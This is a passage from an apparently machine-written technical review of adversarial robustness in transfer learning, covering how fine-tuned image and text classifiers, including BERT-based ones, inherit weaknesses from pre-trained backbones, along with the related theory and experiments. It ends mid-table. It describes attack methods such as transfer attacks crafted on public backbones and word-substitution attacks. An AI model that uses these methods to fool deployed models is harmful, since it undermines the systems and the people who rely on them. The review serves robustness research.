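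The conclusion that robustness does not carry over probably has exceptions. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) starts from the observation that robust networks contain robust features, which a new model could reuse. Hua (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found that linear probing preserves the robustness of a robust pre-trained model particularly well, which makes sense because linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged. An ordinary source model has little robustness to transfer.

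Certified robustness is useful here because weak attacks cannot inflate it. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy. The main way to obtain a certificate is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer with probability at least p, no perturbation shorter than

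R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of its summed squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.841, R is about 0.25. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, this radius covers any change of up to about one level in every value.

*Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes an attempt to pre-train a model that keeps both high clean accuracy and strong certified robustness after fine-tuning. It notes that adversarial training on the source dataset does not guarantee this and lowers clean accuracy. However, pre-training a model specifically for certified robustness would not show whether ordinary pre-training makes models more robust.

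### Why the results conflict

The choice of measure does not explain the conflict. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the fine-tuned models did better on both robust accuracy and decline ratio. In the ImageNet experiments, the fine-tuned models did worse on both measures for all seven targets under the main attack.

The number of attack steps cannot be the whole explanation either. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues also used FGSM, a one-step attack, and at ε = 0.5 their fine-tuned models were less robust than the models trained from scratch on every target.

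FGSM may still have exaggerated the gain on digits. The most relevant evidence comes from Alphabet, an artificial letter dataset that resembles the digit datasets more than the other ImageNet targets do. At ε = 2.0, the model fine-tuned from ImageNet kept 53.13% accuracy under FGSM but 0.00% under PGD-10, while the scratch model kept 97.33% and 95.73%. FGSM greatly overstated the fine-tuned model's robustness but overstated the scratch model's only slightly. If the same happened with the digit classifiers, a stronger attack could reduce or reverse the advantage of the pre-trained ones. This is a guess until someone tests them with AutoAttack, which should take little compute because the networks have only five layers.

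Whether the target dataset contains simple symbols or real objects does not decide whether fine-tuning improves robustness. Fine-tuning helped on the photographs in STL-10 and destroyed robustness on the letters in Alphabet.

There is somewhat better evidence that pre-training helps when target images are scarce. The scratch models for MNIST became less robust as the number of digit images fell, so part of the gain came from a weak baseline. In the ImageNet experiments, fine-tuning improved robustness under AutoAttack only on Flowers, whose standard training set has 10 photographs per species. The largest losses were on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, which have at least 1,000 training images per class. But the scratch model was also more robust on Pets, which has only about 100 training images per breed. Scarce target data probably favours pre-training but does not guarantee that it will help.

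The source's similarity to the target seems the most promising explanation, and both groups have evidence for it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* found that USPS gave a more robust MNIST model than SVHN did. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between ImageNet and each target by comparing the features the ImageNet backbone produced for the two datasets. Decline ratios generally rose with distance and were close to 100% for the most distant targets.

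In each of the five pairs in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the source and target also had the same classes. A model pre-trained on SVHN and fine-tuned on MNIST learns to read digits in both stages, so the source supplies many more examples of the target task. An ImageNet model instead learns to separate 1,000 kinds of object, and the features it learns may be useless or fragile for reading letters. That would explain why more SVHN images improved robustness on MNIST while ImageNet pre-training ruined it on Alphabet.

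The evidence for this is still indirect. ImageNet contains many breeds of cat and dog, yet pre-training on it did not make the Pets model more robust. Neither study varied the overlap in classes while keeping the images fixed. A simple test would be to pre-train some MNIST classifiers on SVHN and others on a shrunken ImageNet, using the same network, number of source images and attacks. If similarity is responsible, pre-training on SVHN should make the classifiers more robust than ones trained from scratch, and pre-training on ImageNet should make them less robust.

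Both groups used ordinary fine-tuning in the digit experiments, so adversarial fine-tuning cannot explain those results. It might explain the benefit Vaishnavi and colleagues found, but it does not reliably produce one. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports that adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary pre-trained models can give poor results even with small perturbations. On difficult tasks or with large perturbations, the transfer can fail almost completely.

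## What a fine-tuned model inherits from its source

Fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights, so a weakness in those weights could survive in the fine-tuned model. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues believe this is why their ImageNet models were so easy to fool. To check, they compared the features of the pre-trained model, the fine-tuned model and a model trained from scratch, and tested whether perturbations made on the pre-trained model also fooled the other two.

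### Similarity of the features

Two networks can hold the same information even if no single feature matches, because one may mix together what the other keeps separate. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows for this. Both networks process the same images, and the matrices L₁ and L₂ record the outputs of one layer from each, with one row per image. CCA then looks for a weighted mix a of the first network's outputs and a weighted mix b of the second's that vary together as closely as possible:

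ρ = ⟨L₁a, L₂b⟩ / (‖L₁a‖·‖L₂b‖).

It repeats the search for further mixes unrelated to the earlier ones, and the average ρ measures how similar the layers are.

Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more similar to the pre-trained model than to the model trained from scratch on most of the seven target datasets. The fine-tuned and scratch models were more alike in their first block of layers than overall, probably because early layers detect edges and simple textures that are useful for almost any image.

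This is weak evidence about robustness. The fine-tuned model began as a copy of the pre-trained one, so some similarity is inevitable. Two models trained from scratch with different random starting weights would also differ somewhat, and the paper describes no such baseline. CCA also can't distinguish a stable outline detector from a fragile texture detector, so it doesn't show which kind the model kept.

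### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern v that makes a model output a chosen label for most images x it is added to. Because the same pattern has to work on many different images, it reflects the model more than any one image. The patterns also work without an image. When Zhang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned letter model only its pattern for "A", it output "A" with 100% confidence. They therefore used these patterns as samples of the features a model relies on.

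For the fine-tuned letter model, the patterns looked like noise. For the model trained from scratch, they contained visible strokes of the chosen letter, so fooling it meant more or less drawing that letter on the image. This fits the AutoAttack results on Alphabet, where the model trained from scratch kept nearly all its accuracy and the fine-tuned one kept none.

The most direct test of inheritance used universal perturbations made on the pre-trained ImageNet model. They clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the models trained from scratch. The latter serve as a control, because a pattern that disrupted any network would have disrupted them too.

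The researchers also tested when the weakness appears. They made universal perturbations on the finished letter models and applied them to the same models at earlier points in training. On the fine-tuned model, the perturbations had a very high success rate from the first batches, when the model had seen few letters, so the backbone must already have responded to these patterns. This test cannot rule out that fine-tuning adds other weaknesses later, and it probably does, since Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall as fine-tuning went on. The test also covers only Alphabet, which looks very little like ImageNet.

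Neither test separates the effect of the source dataset from that of the source model. The patterns might exploit features that any network would learn from ImageNet photographs, or quirks of one network that its fine-tuned copies keep because they start from its weights. Only the first matters to someone choosing a dataset. A simple check would be to make the patterns on one ImageNet network and test them on models fine-tuned from a second network trained on the same photographs from different starting weights.

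### Steepness of the feature space

A model is easier to fool if small changes to an image cause large changes in its features. Zhang and colleagues measured this with local Lipschitzness, which they call the steepness of the feature space:

LL = average over images x of [max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞], over all x′ within ε of x.

Here f(x) is the list of features the backbone produces for x. The numerator adds up the changes in all the features, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value.

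The measured steepness on the Alphabet images was 367.4 for the backbone trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for the one trained on the letters, about 11 times lower.

A short calculation shows why this matters for linear probing. Suppose the final layer gives the correct class a lead of m over another class. Let W be the largest difference between the two classes' weights on any feature, and L the steepness at this image. A perturbation of size ε can change the features by at most Lε in total, so it can reduce the lead by at most WLε. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

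ε < m / (WL).

If m and W are equal for both backbones, the safe perturbation size is 11 times smaller with ImageNet features. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that the robustness of a backbone's features can limit the robustness of a linear classifier built on them, whatever the pre-training method.

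But m and W are unlikely to be equal. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the steepness ten times higher. Part of the gap between 367.4 and 32.9 could therefore come from larger feature values. Dividing steepness by the typical distance between the features of different letters would give a fairer comparison.

The example also changes two things at once, because the letters are both simpler than ImageNet and identical to the target. The ImageNet features may be steep because ImageNet is rich or because it has little to do with letters. Measuring a backbone trained on another simple dataset, such as handwritten digits, would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also penalised steepness during fine-tuning as a remedy.

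### Distance between source and target

Dissimilarity between source and target may make the inherited weakness worse, since decline ratios tended to rise with the distance between ImageNet's features and the target's. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = max over J of [average of J(source features) − average of J(target features)].

J is any function from a restricted family of smooth functions. If the two sets of features have the same distribution, every J has the same expected value on both, so MMD is zero.

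The decline ratio was almost 100% when MMD was above 1.0, but there are only seven targets. Five have decline ratios between 70% and 83%, while CIFAR-10 and Alphabet have 98.6% and 97.1%, so the correlation depends heavily on these two. CIFAR-10 contains cats, dogs and trucks, as ImageNet does. If its MMD from ImageNet is large, the reason is probably its tiny, blurred images rather than their subjects, so a user can't judge this distance from the class names alone.

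The pattern also depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the decline ratios in the same paper are between 88% and 100% for all seven targets. Food, at 99.7%, is slightly worse than CIFAR-10, at 99.6%. Almost every fine-tuned model fails under this attack, so distance can make little difference to the ratio.

Zhang and colleagues also suggested that non-robust features transfer more easily than meaningful ones. They noted that linear probing on ImageNet features gave 59.6% clean accuracy on Alphabet and no robust accuracy, although the two datasets have little in common. Guessing would score about 4%, but a frozen backbone with random weights might also separate letters fairly well, so the result should be compared with that baseline.

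### Larger backbones

Zhang and colleagues expected a network to rely more on non-robust features when it is too small for its source task. They fine-tuned five ImageNet backbones of increasing size and averaged the results over the seven targets.

| Backbone | Size (MB) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Decline ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.7 | 90.24 | 16.71 | 81.47 |
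| ResNet-50 | 90.1 | 92.36 | 21.07 | 78.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 162.8 | 92.58 | 23.43 | 75.53 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 255.4 | 92.91 | 26.73 | 72.01 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 477.0 | 93.01 | 29.64 | 69.12 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose with every increase in backbone size, so a user who can run a larger backbone does not have to trade one for the other here. The largest backbone scored 2.8 points higher than the smallest on clean accuracy and 12.9 points higher on robust accuracy.

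Whether larger models inherit less is less clear. The averages include no models of the same sizes trained from scratch, and larger networks might do better against this attack regardless of how they are initialized. If the capacity explanation is right, a richer source should reduce a large backbone's robustness less than a small one's. Repeating the comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet animals using backbones of two sizes would test that.

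### Later evidence from image models

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* is the best later test of whether a backbone's weaknesses predict those of the adapted model. The study covers eight ResNet-50 backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, seven without labels and one with them. For each backbone, the researchers measured how much attacks reduced accuracy on ImageNet and, after adaptation, on other datasets. They then correlated the two drops, both by rank (Spearman) and by size (Pearson).

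| Attack | Linear probing: Spearman / Pearson | Full fine-tuning: Spearman / Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Made for each image | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.12 / 0.36 |
| Universal | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.93 |

Linear probing does not change the backbone, so, as expected, the backbones most vulnerable on ImageNet were also the most vulnerable on the new tasks. After full fine-tuning, this correlation nearly disappeared for perturbations made for each image but remained strong for universal ones. Full fine-tuning also left the models less vulnerable on average. Attacks made for each image reduced accuracy by 49%, compared with 60% after linear probing.

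Eight models are too few to show that the correlation disappears. The 95% confidence interval around a Pearson correlation of 0.36 runs from about −0.46 to 0.85. For 0.93 it runs from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the evidence that universal weaknesses persist is much stronger. This matters for the ImageNet probes because Zhang and colleagues traced inheritance only with universal perturbations. Their results may be weak evidence about attacks tailored to each image, the kind usually used to measure robust accuracy.

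Since all eight backbones learned from ImageNet, the differences in what they passed on must have come from how they were trained.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) adapted 21 self-supervised backbones to four target datasets, producing 352 models. Perturbations made on one adapted model often fooled another with the same backbone if the second model's backbone had been frozen during adaptation, but worked much less well if the second model had been fully fine-tuned. Perturbations made on the public backbone alone worked in both cases and were nearly as effective as attacks that used the adapted model's own weights.

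Arakelyan and colleagues also report that these perturbations did better than a strong black-box attack, which had no access to any weights. But they allowed that attack only ten queries per image, while noting that such attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000, so the comparison with white-box attacks is more informative.

Vision transformers show a similar weakness. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) took transformers pre-trained in three ways and adapted them to ten datasets. Perturbations made on the pre-trained models at ε = 10/255 raised the average error rate of the fully fine-tuned models to 93.1%. The rate was about 95% for models adapted with LoRA and AdaptFormer, which train small added modules and freeze the original weights.

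These rates count every error, including those the model would have made without an attack. The experiment also had no model trained from scratch for comparison, and ε was 20 times larger than in Zhang and colleagues' main tests, so some of the damage may not be inherited. Changing the source model gives better evidence of inheritance. When Zheng and colleagues started from a transformer that had gone through adversarial pre-training, the error rate stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning.

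They also tested three model sizes on four targets and reported average error rates of 93.1%, 88.3% and 75.3%, from smallest to largest. This seems to support the capacity result, but only the largest model clearly did better, since their main results for the middle size give an average error of about 95% on the same four targets.

### Text models

Inheritance also occurs in text models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In each pair, one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. Since ε has no direct equivalent in text, the researchers used six attacks that alter characters, words or phrasing.

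Attacks that succeeded on a text with the original model also succeeded with the fine-tuned model 78.57% of the time on average (71.3% according to the paper's introduction). The success rate on ordinary test texts was 58.24%, so the evidence for inheritance is the difference of about 20 points.

Even that 20-point difference may overstate the effect of fine-tuning. Some texts, such as a review whose tone depends on one word, are easy to attack whatever the model. The texts on which the first model failed probably include more of these than usual, so an unrelated model would probably also do worse on them than it usually does. Testing an unrelated model on the same texts would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

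Fine-tuning also changed robustness, and the direction depended on the type of model. Attack success rose by an average of 16.84 points in the eight pairs based on BERT, a widely used language model, but fell in the two pairs based on Electra. Electra learns during pre-training to spot words that another network has replaced, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this helps it resist attacks that replace words. The idea is plausible, but two pairs are limited evidence.

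### Whether the inherited features belong to the data

The inheritance account relies on the idea that non-robust features are real patterns in the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenged this. They built one set of images containing only the non-robust features used by an ordinary classifier, and another containing only the features used by an adversarially trained one. They then trained networks on each set in four ways. One used labels. The other three learned by matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing parts, or removing noise. For each network they calculated

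relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the extracted features / accuracy after training on natural images,

using linear probing for the three methods without labels.

Across the four methods, the lowest relative usefulness on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it was 0.134 and 0.672. In training with labels, however, the non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular way of training. Perturbations also transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

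The two accounts are compatible in the ImageNet experiments, because Zhang and colleagues used labels in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and a shortcut that helps with one labelled task could easily carry over to another. But the objection weakens their suggestion that non-robust features transfer better than meaningful ones, since that may hold only when the training method stays the same.

It also doesn't rule out inheritance when the training method changes. Arakelyan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues adapted self-supervised backbones with labels, and perturbations made on those backbones still worked on the adapted models. A fine-tuned model can keep a weakness because it keeps most of the weights, whether or not the underlying feature is useful for the new task. The objection relies on training a new network on non-robust features, and a new network can't inherit a weakness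 this way. The nearly absent correlation for attacks made for each image might mean that fine-tuning with labels replaces some features that only the earlier method needed, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Some weaknesses are also shared across training methods, though many are not. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated images built on three differently trained backbones, CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Perturbations transferred between Swin and CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time, while those made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin.

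The objection mainly means that a source cannot be chosen by the dataset's content alone. Two backbones trained on the same photographs can pass on different weaknesses if their training methods differ.

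## Theory: why richer data can help accuracy and hurt robustness

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a detailed source dataset to raise accuracy, and to expect some accurate models to be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But researchers have proved these effects in separate mathematical models, and nobody seems to have combined the results into a theorem about choosing a source dataset.

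### Finer labels and rarer features

Suppose the target task is to tell cats from dogs. Ear shape is enough to classify most photographs, so a network trained on the labels "cat" and "dog" may learn little else and then fail on a close-up of fur. A network trained on the labels "Persian" and "poodle" also has to learn about coats, which helps with the close-up. Hong, Cui and colleagues prove a version of this argument in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024).

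In the model, an image is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to all dogs, about as many contain a feature of one breed, and the rest are noise. Hard images lack the common feature and contain distractions, such as faint traces of the other class. The network has two layers and trains only on easy images, which have both features.

With b breeds, each breed's feature appears in only about one in b dog images. If the label is just "dog", the neurons that detect a breed's feature grow about b times more slowly than those that detect the common feature. The common feature soon brings the training loss close to zero, after which the network learns little more. By then, the network's response to a breed's feature is at most about log(d)/b, where d is the number of values in a patch. This is close to zero when there are many breeds. If the labels name the breeds, both features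 appear equally often within each label, so the network learns both. Easy images cause few errors with either kind of label, but the error on hard images approaches zero as d grows only if the labels name the breeds. With coarse labels, it stays above a fixed level.

The theorem assumes that the source and target images come from the same distribution, that the labels are correct, and that the number of breeds is not extremely large. It therefore applies only when the labels change and the image distribution stays the same.

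The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the work, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k with its labels merged to different degrees, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1k. Accuracy rose with the number of source classes. With about 1,000 classes, the model did hardly better than one trained on ImageNet-1k alone, despite seeing far more images. But when they fine-tuned models to recognise 11 broad groups in iNaturalist 2021, a set of photographs of living things, error fell only until there were about 1,000 source classes, then rose.

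These experiments keep the source images fixed and change only their labels, but they measure only accuracy. Attacking the same models would directly test whether label detail affects robustness.

In the theorem's model, a breed's rarer feature is exactly as strong as the common one, so an attacker would need just as large a change to erase it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, suggests why real breed features might be more fragile. A network that is more sensitive to the differences between dog species gains accuracy, but smaller perturbations may then be enough to change its answer. This is a plausible guess, but the paper did not test it by varying the labels.

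### Many weak features

The usual explanation for why accurate models can be fragile comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They consider a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution:

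xᵢ ~ N(ηy, 1).

Here η is small, so each weak feature is nearly all noise. Averaging them leaves the mean at ηy but cuts the variance from 1 to 1/d. If the attacker can shift every feature by ε, a classifier that uses only this average has

clean accuracy = Φ(η√d), robust accuracy = Φ((η − ε)√d),

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.0233, one weak feature predicts the label 50.9% of the time, while the average of all 10,000 predicts it Φ(2.33) = 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 2η = 0.0466 against the label, each feature's mean moves from ηy to −ηy and accuracy falls to Φ(−2.33) = 1%. The shift is less than a twentieth of a feature's standard deviation, but many tiny changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models.

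If a richer dataset supplies more weak features, the model also shows what should happen as d grows. With η still at 0.0233:

| Weak features | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at ε = η/2 (%) | Robust accuracy at ε = 2η (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 87.8 | 72.0 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 87.8 | 1.0 |

Adding weak features always raises clean accuracy. It lowers robust accuracy only when ε is larger than η, and raises it when ε is smaller. So even in the model that best supports the worry that rich sources hurt robustness, whether weak features help or hurt it depends on the size of the attack.

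A classifier could use x₁ instead, which an attacker with a small ε cannot flip. With p = 0.95, it would get 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do much better on both counts. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

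The proof relies on the fact that a shift of 2η makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. When x₁ is +1 and the weak features indicate −1, the input could be an attacked positive or an unaltered negative with a misleading x₁. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so answering +1 is right for the attacked positives and wrong for the unaltered negatives. The attacked positives are p/(1 − p) times as common, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error.

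This trade-off is a property of the data, so more training examples cannot remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST with linear classifiers. As they trained on more of the weakly predictive features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Real photographs may behave differently, since the theoretical model assumes that no classifier is both very accurate and robust. The model also includes only one dataset, so it does not cover transfer.

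### An extension to fine-tuning, and an error in it

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues extended this model to fine-tuning before running their experiments. Their pre-trained classifier gives each of the d weak features a weight of 1/d. Fine-tuning then adds another 1/d to k of these weights. They calculate that the weighted sum has a mean of (d + k)η/d in the direction of the label and a variance of (d + k)/d². For 99% accuracy, this requires

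η ≥ 2.33/√(d + k).

Full fine-tuning corresponds to k = d, which lowers the requirement from 2.33/√d to 2.33/√(2d). The paper concludes that full fine-tuning lets a model reach high accuracy from weaker features, which leaves it more vulnerable.

The variance is wrong. The k updated features are variables that the classifier already uses, so fine-tuning counts them twice instead of adding new ones. Doubling a variable's weight multiplies its contribution to the variance by four. The k updated features therefore contribute 4k/d² and the others (d − k)/d², which gives

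variance = (d + 3k)/d²,

and the requirement becomes

η ≥ 2.33·√(d + 3k)/(d + k).

At k = d the requirement is 2.33/√d, the same as before fine-tuning, because doubling every weight doubles the sum without changing its sign, so no prediction changes. For k between 0 and d, the requirement is slightly stricter than before, by at most 6%. With d = 10,000, the published formula gives η = 0.0165 for full fine-tuning, but the classifier would then have about 95% accuracy, not 99%.

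The published formula would be correct if fine-tuning added k new weak features that the pre-trained model had ignored. This may be closer to what Li and colleagues meant, since they describe fine-tuning as learning more non-robust features. This version of the theory would predict higher clean accuracy after fine-tuning and lower robust accuracy against attacks larger than η. But it would assume that fine-tuning adds weak features, which is the main thing to explain. The error does not affect their measurements, which do not use the formula.

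### Finer labels can also improve robustness

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about detailed labels. Its data form c clusters in d dimensions, and the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √d. Each of the two classes contains about half of the clusters.

When a two-layer network trains on the two class labels, gradient descent makes each neuron respond to the average of all the centres in a class. This gives nearly perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit it by subtracting slightly more than 1/c of every centre in the correct class and adding the same fraction of every centre in the other. The neurons sum these changes, which changes the predicted class. The perturbation's length is about √(d/c), which for c = 100 clusters is a tenth of the length of one centre.

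When the network trains on cluster labels instead, each neuron learns a single cluster centre. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its clusters. The attacker now gains little from small changes to many centres, and the network withstands perturbations up to a constant fraction of √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The attack works as it does in the weak-features model, but here every cluster has its own strong feature. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists, and the finer labels help gradient descent find it. So whether detailed labels help or hurt may depend on the strength of the features that distinguish the finer classes. For example, a small perturbation can't hide the differences between a giraffe and a horse, but it may hide those between two breeds of terrier.

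The proof applies only when the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as c¹⁰ and training starts from very small random weights. Fine labels alone do not guarantee robustness. *Feature Averaging* describes a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but still averages the centres and remains fragile.

Some experiments support the result under looser conditions. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using either all ten labels or two groups of five, and tested both on the two-group task. The network trained with ten labels was more robust to PGD attacks. On MNIST, training with ten digit labels also gave more robustness than training with "odd" and "even". As with Hong and colleagues, only the labels changed between conditions. Neither the theorems nor these tests include a separate target dataset.

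### How stable features protect a linear classifier

Nern and colleagues did study transfer. Their first theorem follows the same reasoning as the earlier steepness calculation for linear probing, with a backbone g and a final linear layer W. For an image x that the classifier assigns to class y, they prove that no allowed perturbation δ can change the answer as long as

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

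Here f_j is the score of class j and W_j is its row of weights. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by 3 points, and the two rows differ by a vector of length 1.5. The features can then move a distance of up to 2 without changing the predicted class.

A second theorem bounds the average damage. Let S, the sensitivity score, be the largest distance an attacker can move the features, averaged over the images. For the usual classification loss on a given set of images,

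loss under attack − ordinary loss ≤ 2·S·(length of the longest row of W).

Both theorems guarantee that the linear classifier on top of a backbone is fairly robust if the backbone's features are stable. They guarantee nothing if the features are unstable, but the classifier may still be robust, because the features might move in directions that don't affect W's output.

Nern and colleagues tested this by transferring two adversarially pre-trained backbones to CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings).

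| Source | Target | Sensitivity score | Images with a guarantee (%) | Robust accuracy, linear probing (%) | Robust accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 26.3 | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
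| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |

Every image with a guarantee survived the attack, as the theorem requires. But many images without one survived too, and the bound on the loss was 12 to 55 times larger than the actual increase. The score is still a useful warning for linear probing. The ImageNet backbone had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet, and robustness collapsed on the two targets where the score was much higher. Users can calculate the score on their own images before labelling any.

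After full fine-tuning, the score no longer predicts robustness. The two cases with the highest scores became much more robust than under linear probing, while all three CIFAR-100 cases became less robust. For the CIFAR-10 target, CIFAR-100 is the better source with linear probing, but ImageNet is better with full fine-tuning. The two backbones came from different research groups, so the dataset may not be the only reason for this difference. Still, the theorem applies to frozen features, so it is a poor guide to robustness after full fine-tuning, which changes them.

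### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, propose a measure that comes from the dataset alone. Label sharpness captures how similar two images can be while having different labels. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, it is

K = max over pairs of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

which is simply one divided by the distance between the closest two images with different labels. They estimate it from 1,000 images. Scans tend to have a higher K than everyday photographs, around 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1 × 10⁻⁴, because a small tumour can change the label while leaving most of the scan the same.

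Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average perturbation needed to fool the model. With enough training data, this bound scales as 1/K, where K is the steepness of the true labels. The proof first shows that a model whose output changes slowly as the image changes must be hard to fool, and then that the model's steepness approaches K as the training set grows.

Since this is only a lower bound, a high K weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that the model is fragile. The second step also seems to have a gap, because it compares the model with the true labels only on natural images. An attacker can use images that would never occur naturally, and the model could be much steeper on those images.

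Konz and Mazurowski tested the prediction on seven medical and four natural datasets, using six networks and FGSM attacks at four values of ε. For each combination of network and ε, they correlated K with how much the attack raised the loss.

| Datasets | Correlation between K and damage |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| Seven medical | −0.23 to 0.71 |
| Four natural | −0.66 to −0.24 |

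Across all the datasets, higher sharpness goes with more damage, as predicted. But among the natural datasets, every correlation has the opposite sign. The overall pattern therefore comes largely from the gap between medical and natural images, which differ in many ways besides K. Four datasets are too few to show that the relationship reverses, but they don't support using label sharpness to choose between sources like CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

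Label sharpness (K) is probably the closest thing this literature has to a measure of label detail. Konz and Mazurowski suggest a multi-class version in which any two different labels differ by 1. Splitting a class can then only raise K, because more pairs of images have different labels. The robustness guarantee therefore gets weaker as labels get finer, although *Feature Averaging* proves that finer labels can make a network more robust. These results are compatible because a model can be much more robust than it is guaranteed to be.

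### The missing theorem

No theorem here links the semantic richness of a source dataset to robustness after full fine-tuning. Proving one would require analyzing gradient descent on the source and then on the target. It would also require a measure of richness, and data in which some of the rarer features are strong and others weak.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a partly similar setting, in which a model learns from many source tasks and then faces new ones. Kumano proves that ordinary pre-training falls short of the best possible robustness even with unlimited source tasks, while adversarial pre-training can reach it. Ordinary pre-training falls short because an accurate classifier gives a lot of weight to any feature with little noise, even if the feature is tiny and easy to reverse.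 More source tasks do not change this. However, the model adapts by reading examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, so the result does not cover fine-tuning. The result also does not show that a variety of source tasks harms robustness, only that variety is not enough to achieve the best possible robustness.

The remaining explanation comes from Zhang and colleagues, who hypothesized that hard source tasks and limited capacity lead a model to rely on non-robust features. They called for more study of how models learn features.

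The weak-features model gives some support to the claim about hard tasks, since a hard task could be one where the strong feature is less reliable. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.8, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 4% robust accuracy instead of 19%. Distinguishing similar breeds might be such a task, because their outlines are nearly the same. But the bound applies to the source task, and an easier target task might have reliable strong features that full fine-tuning could learn to use.

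None of these theorems supports the claim about capacity. In the weak-features model, the trade-off holds for every classifier, however large, so using a bigger network could not remove it. Zhang and colleagues did find that larger backbones gave more robust models, but their hypothesis is only one possible explanation.

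## Adversarial training on the source, the target or both

Someone who wants a robust model can change how it trains instead of what it trains on. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over images of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε].

In practice, each step of adversarial training runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions, which makes training several times slower. A developer can train this way on the source dataset (adversarial pre-training), on the target (adversarial fine-tuning) or on both.

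### One source, four ways to train

Zhang and colleagues compared all the combinations on ResNet-18, with ImageNet as the source dataset. Each cell shows clean and robust accuracy (%), with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at ε = 0.5.

| Target | Ordinary training | Adversarial pre-training | Adversarial fine-tuning | Both |
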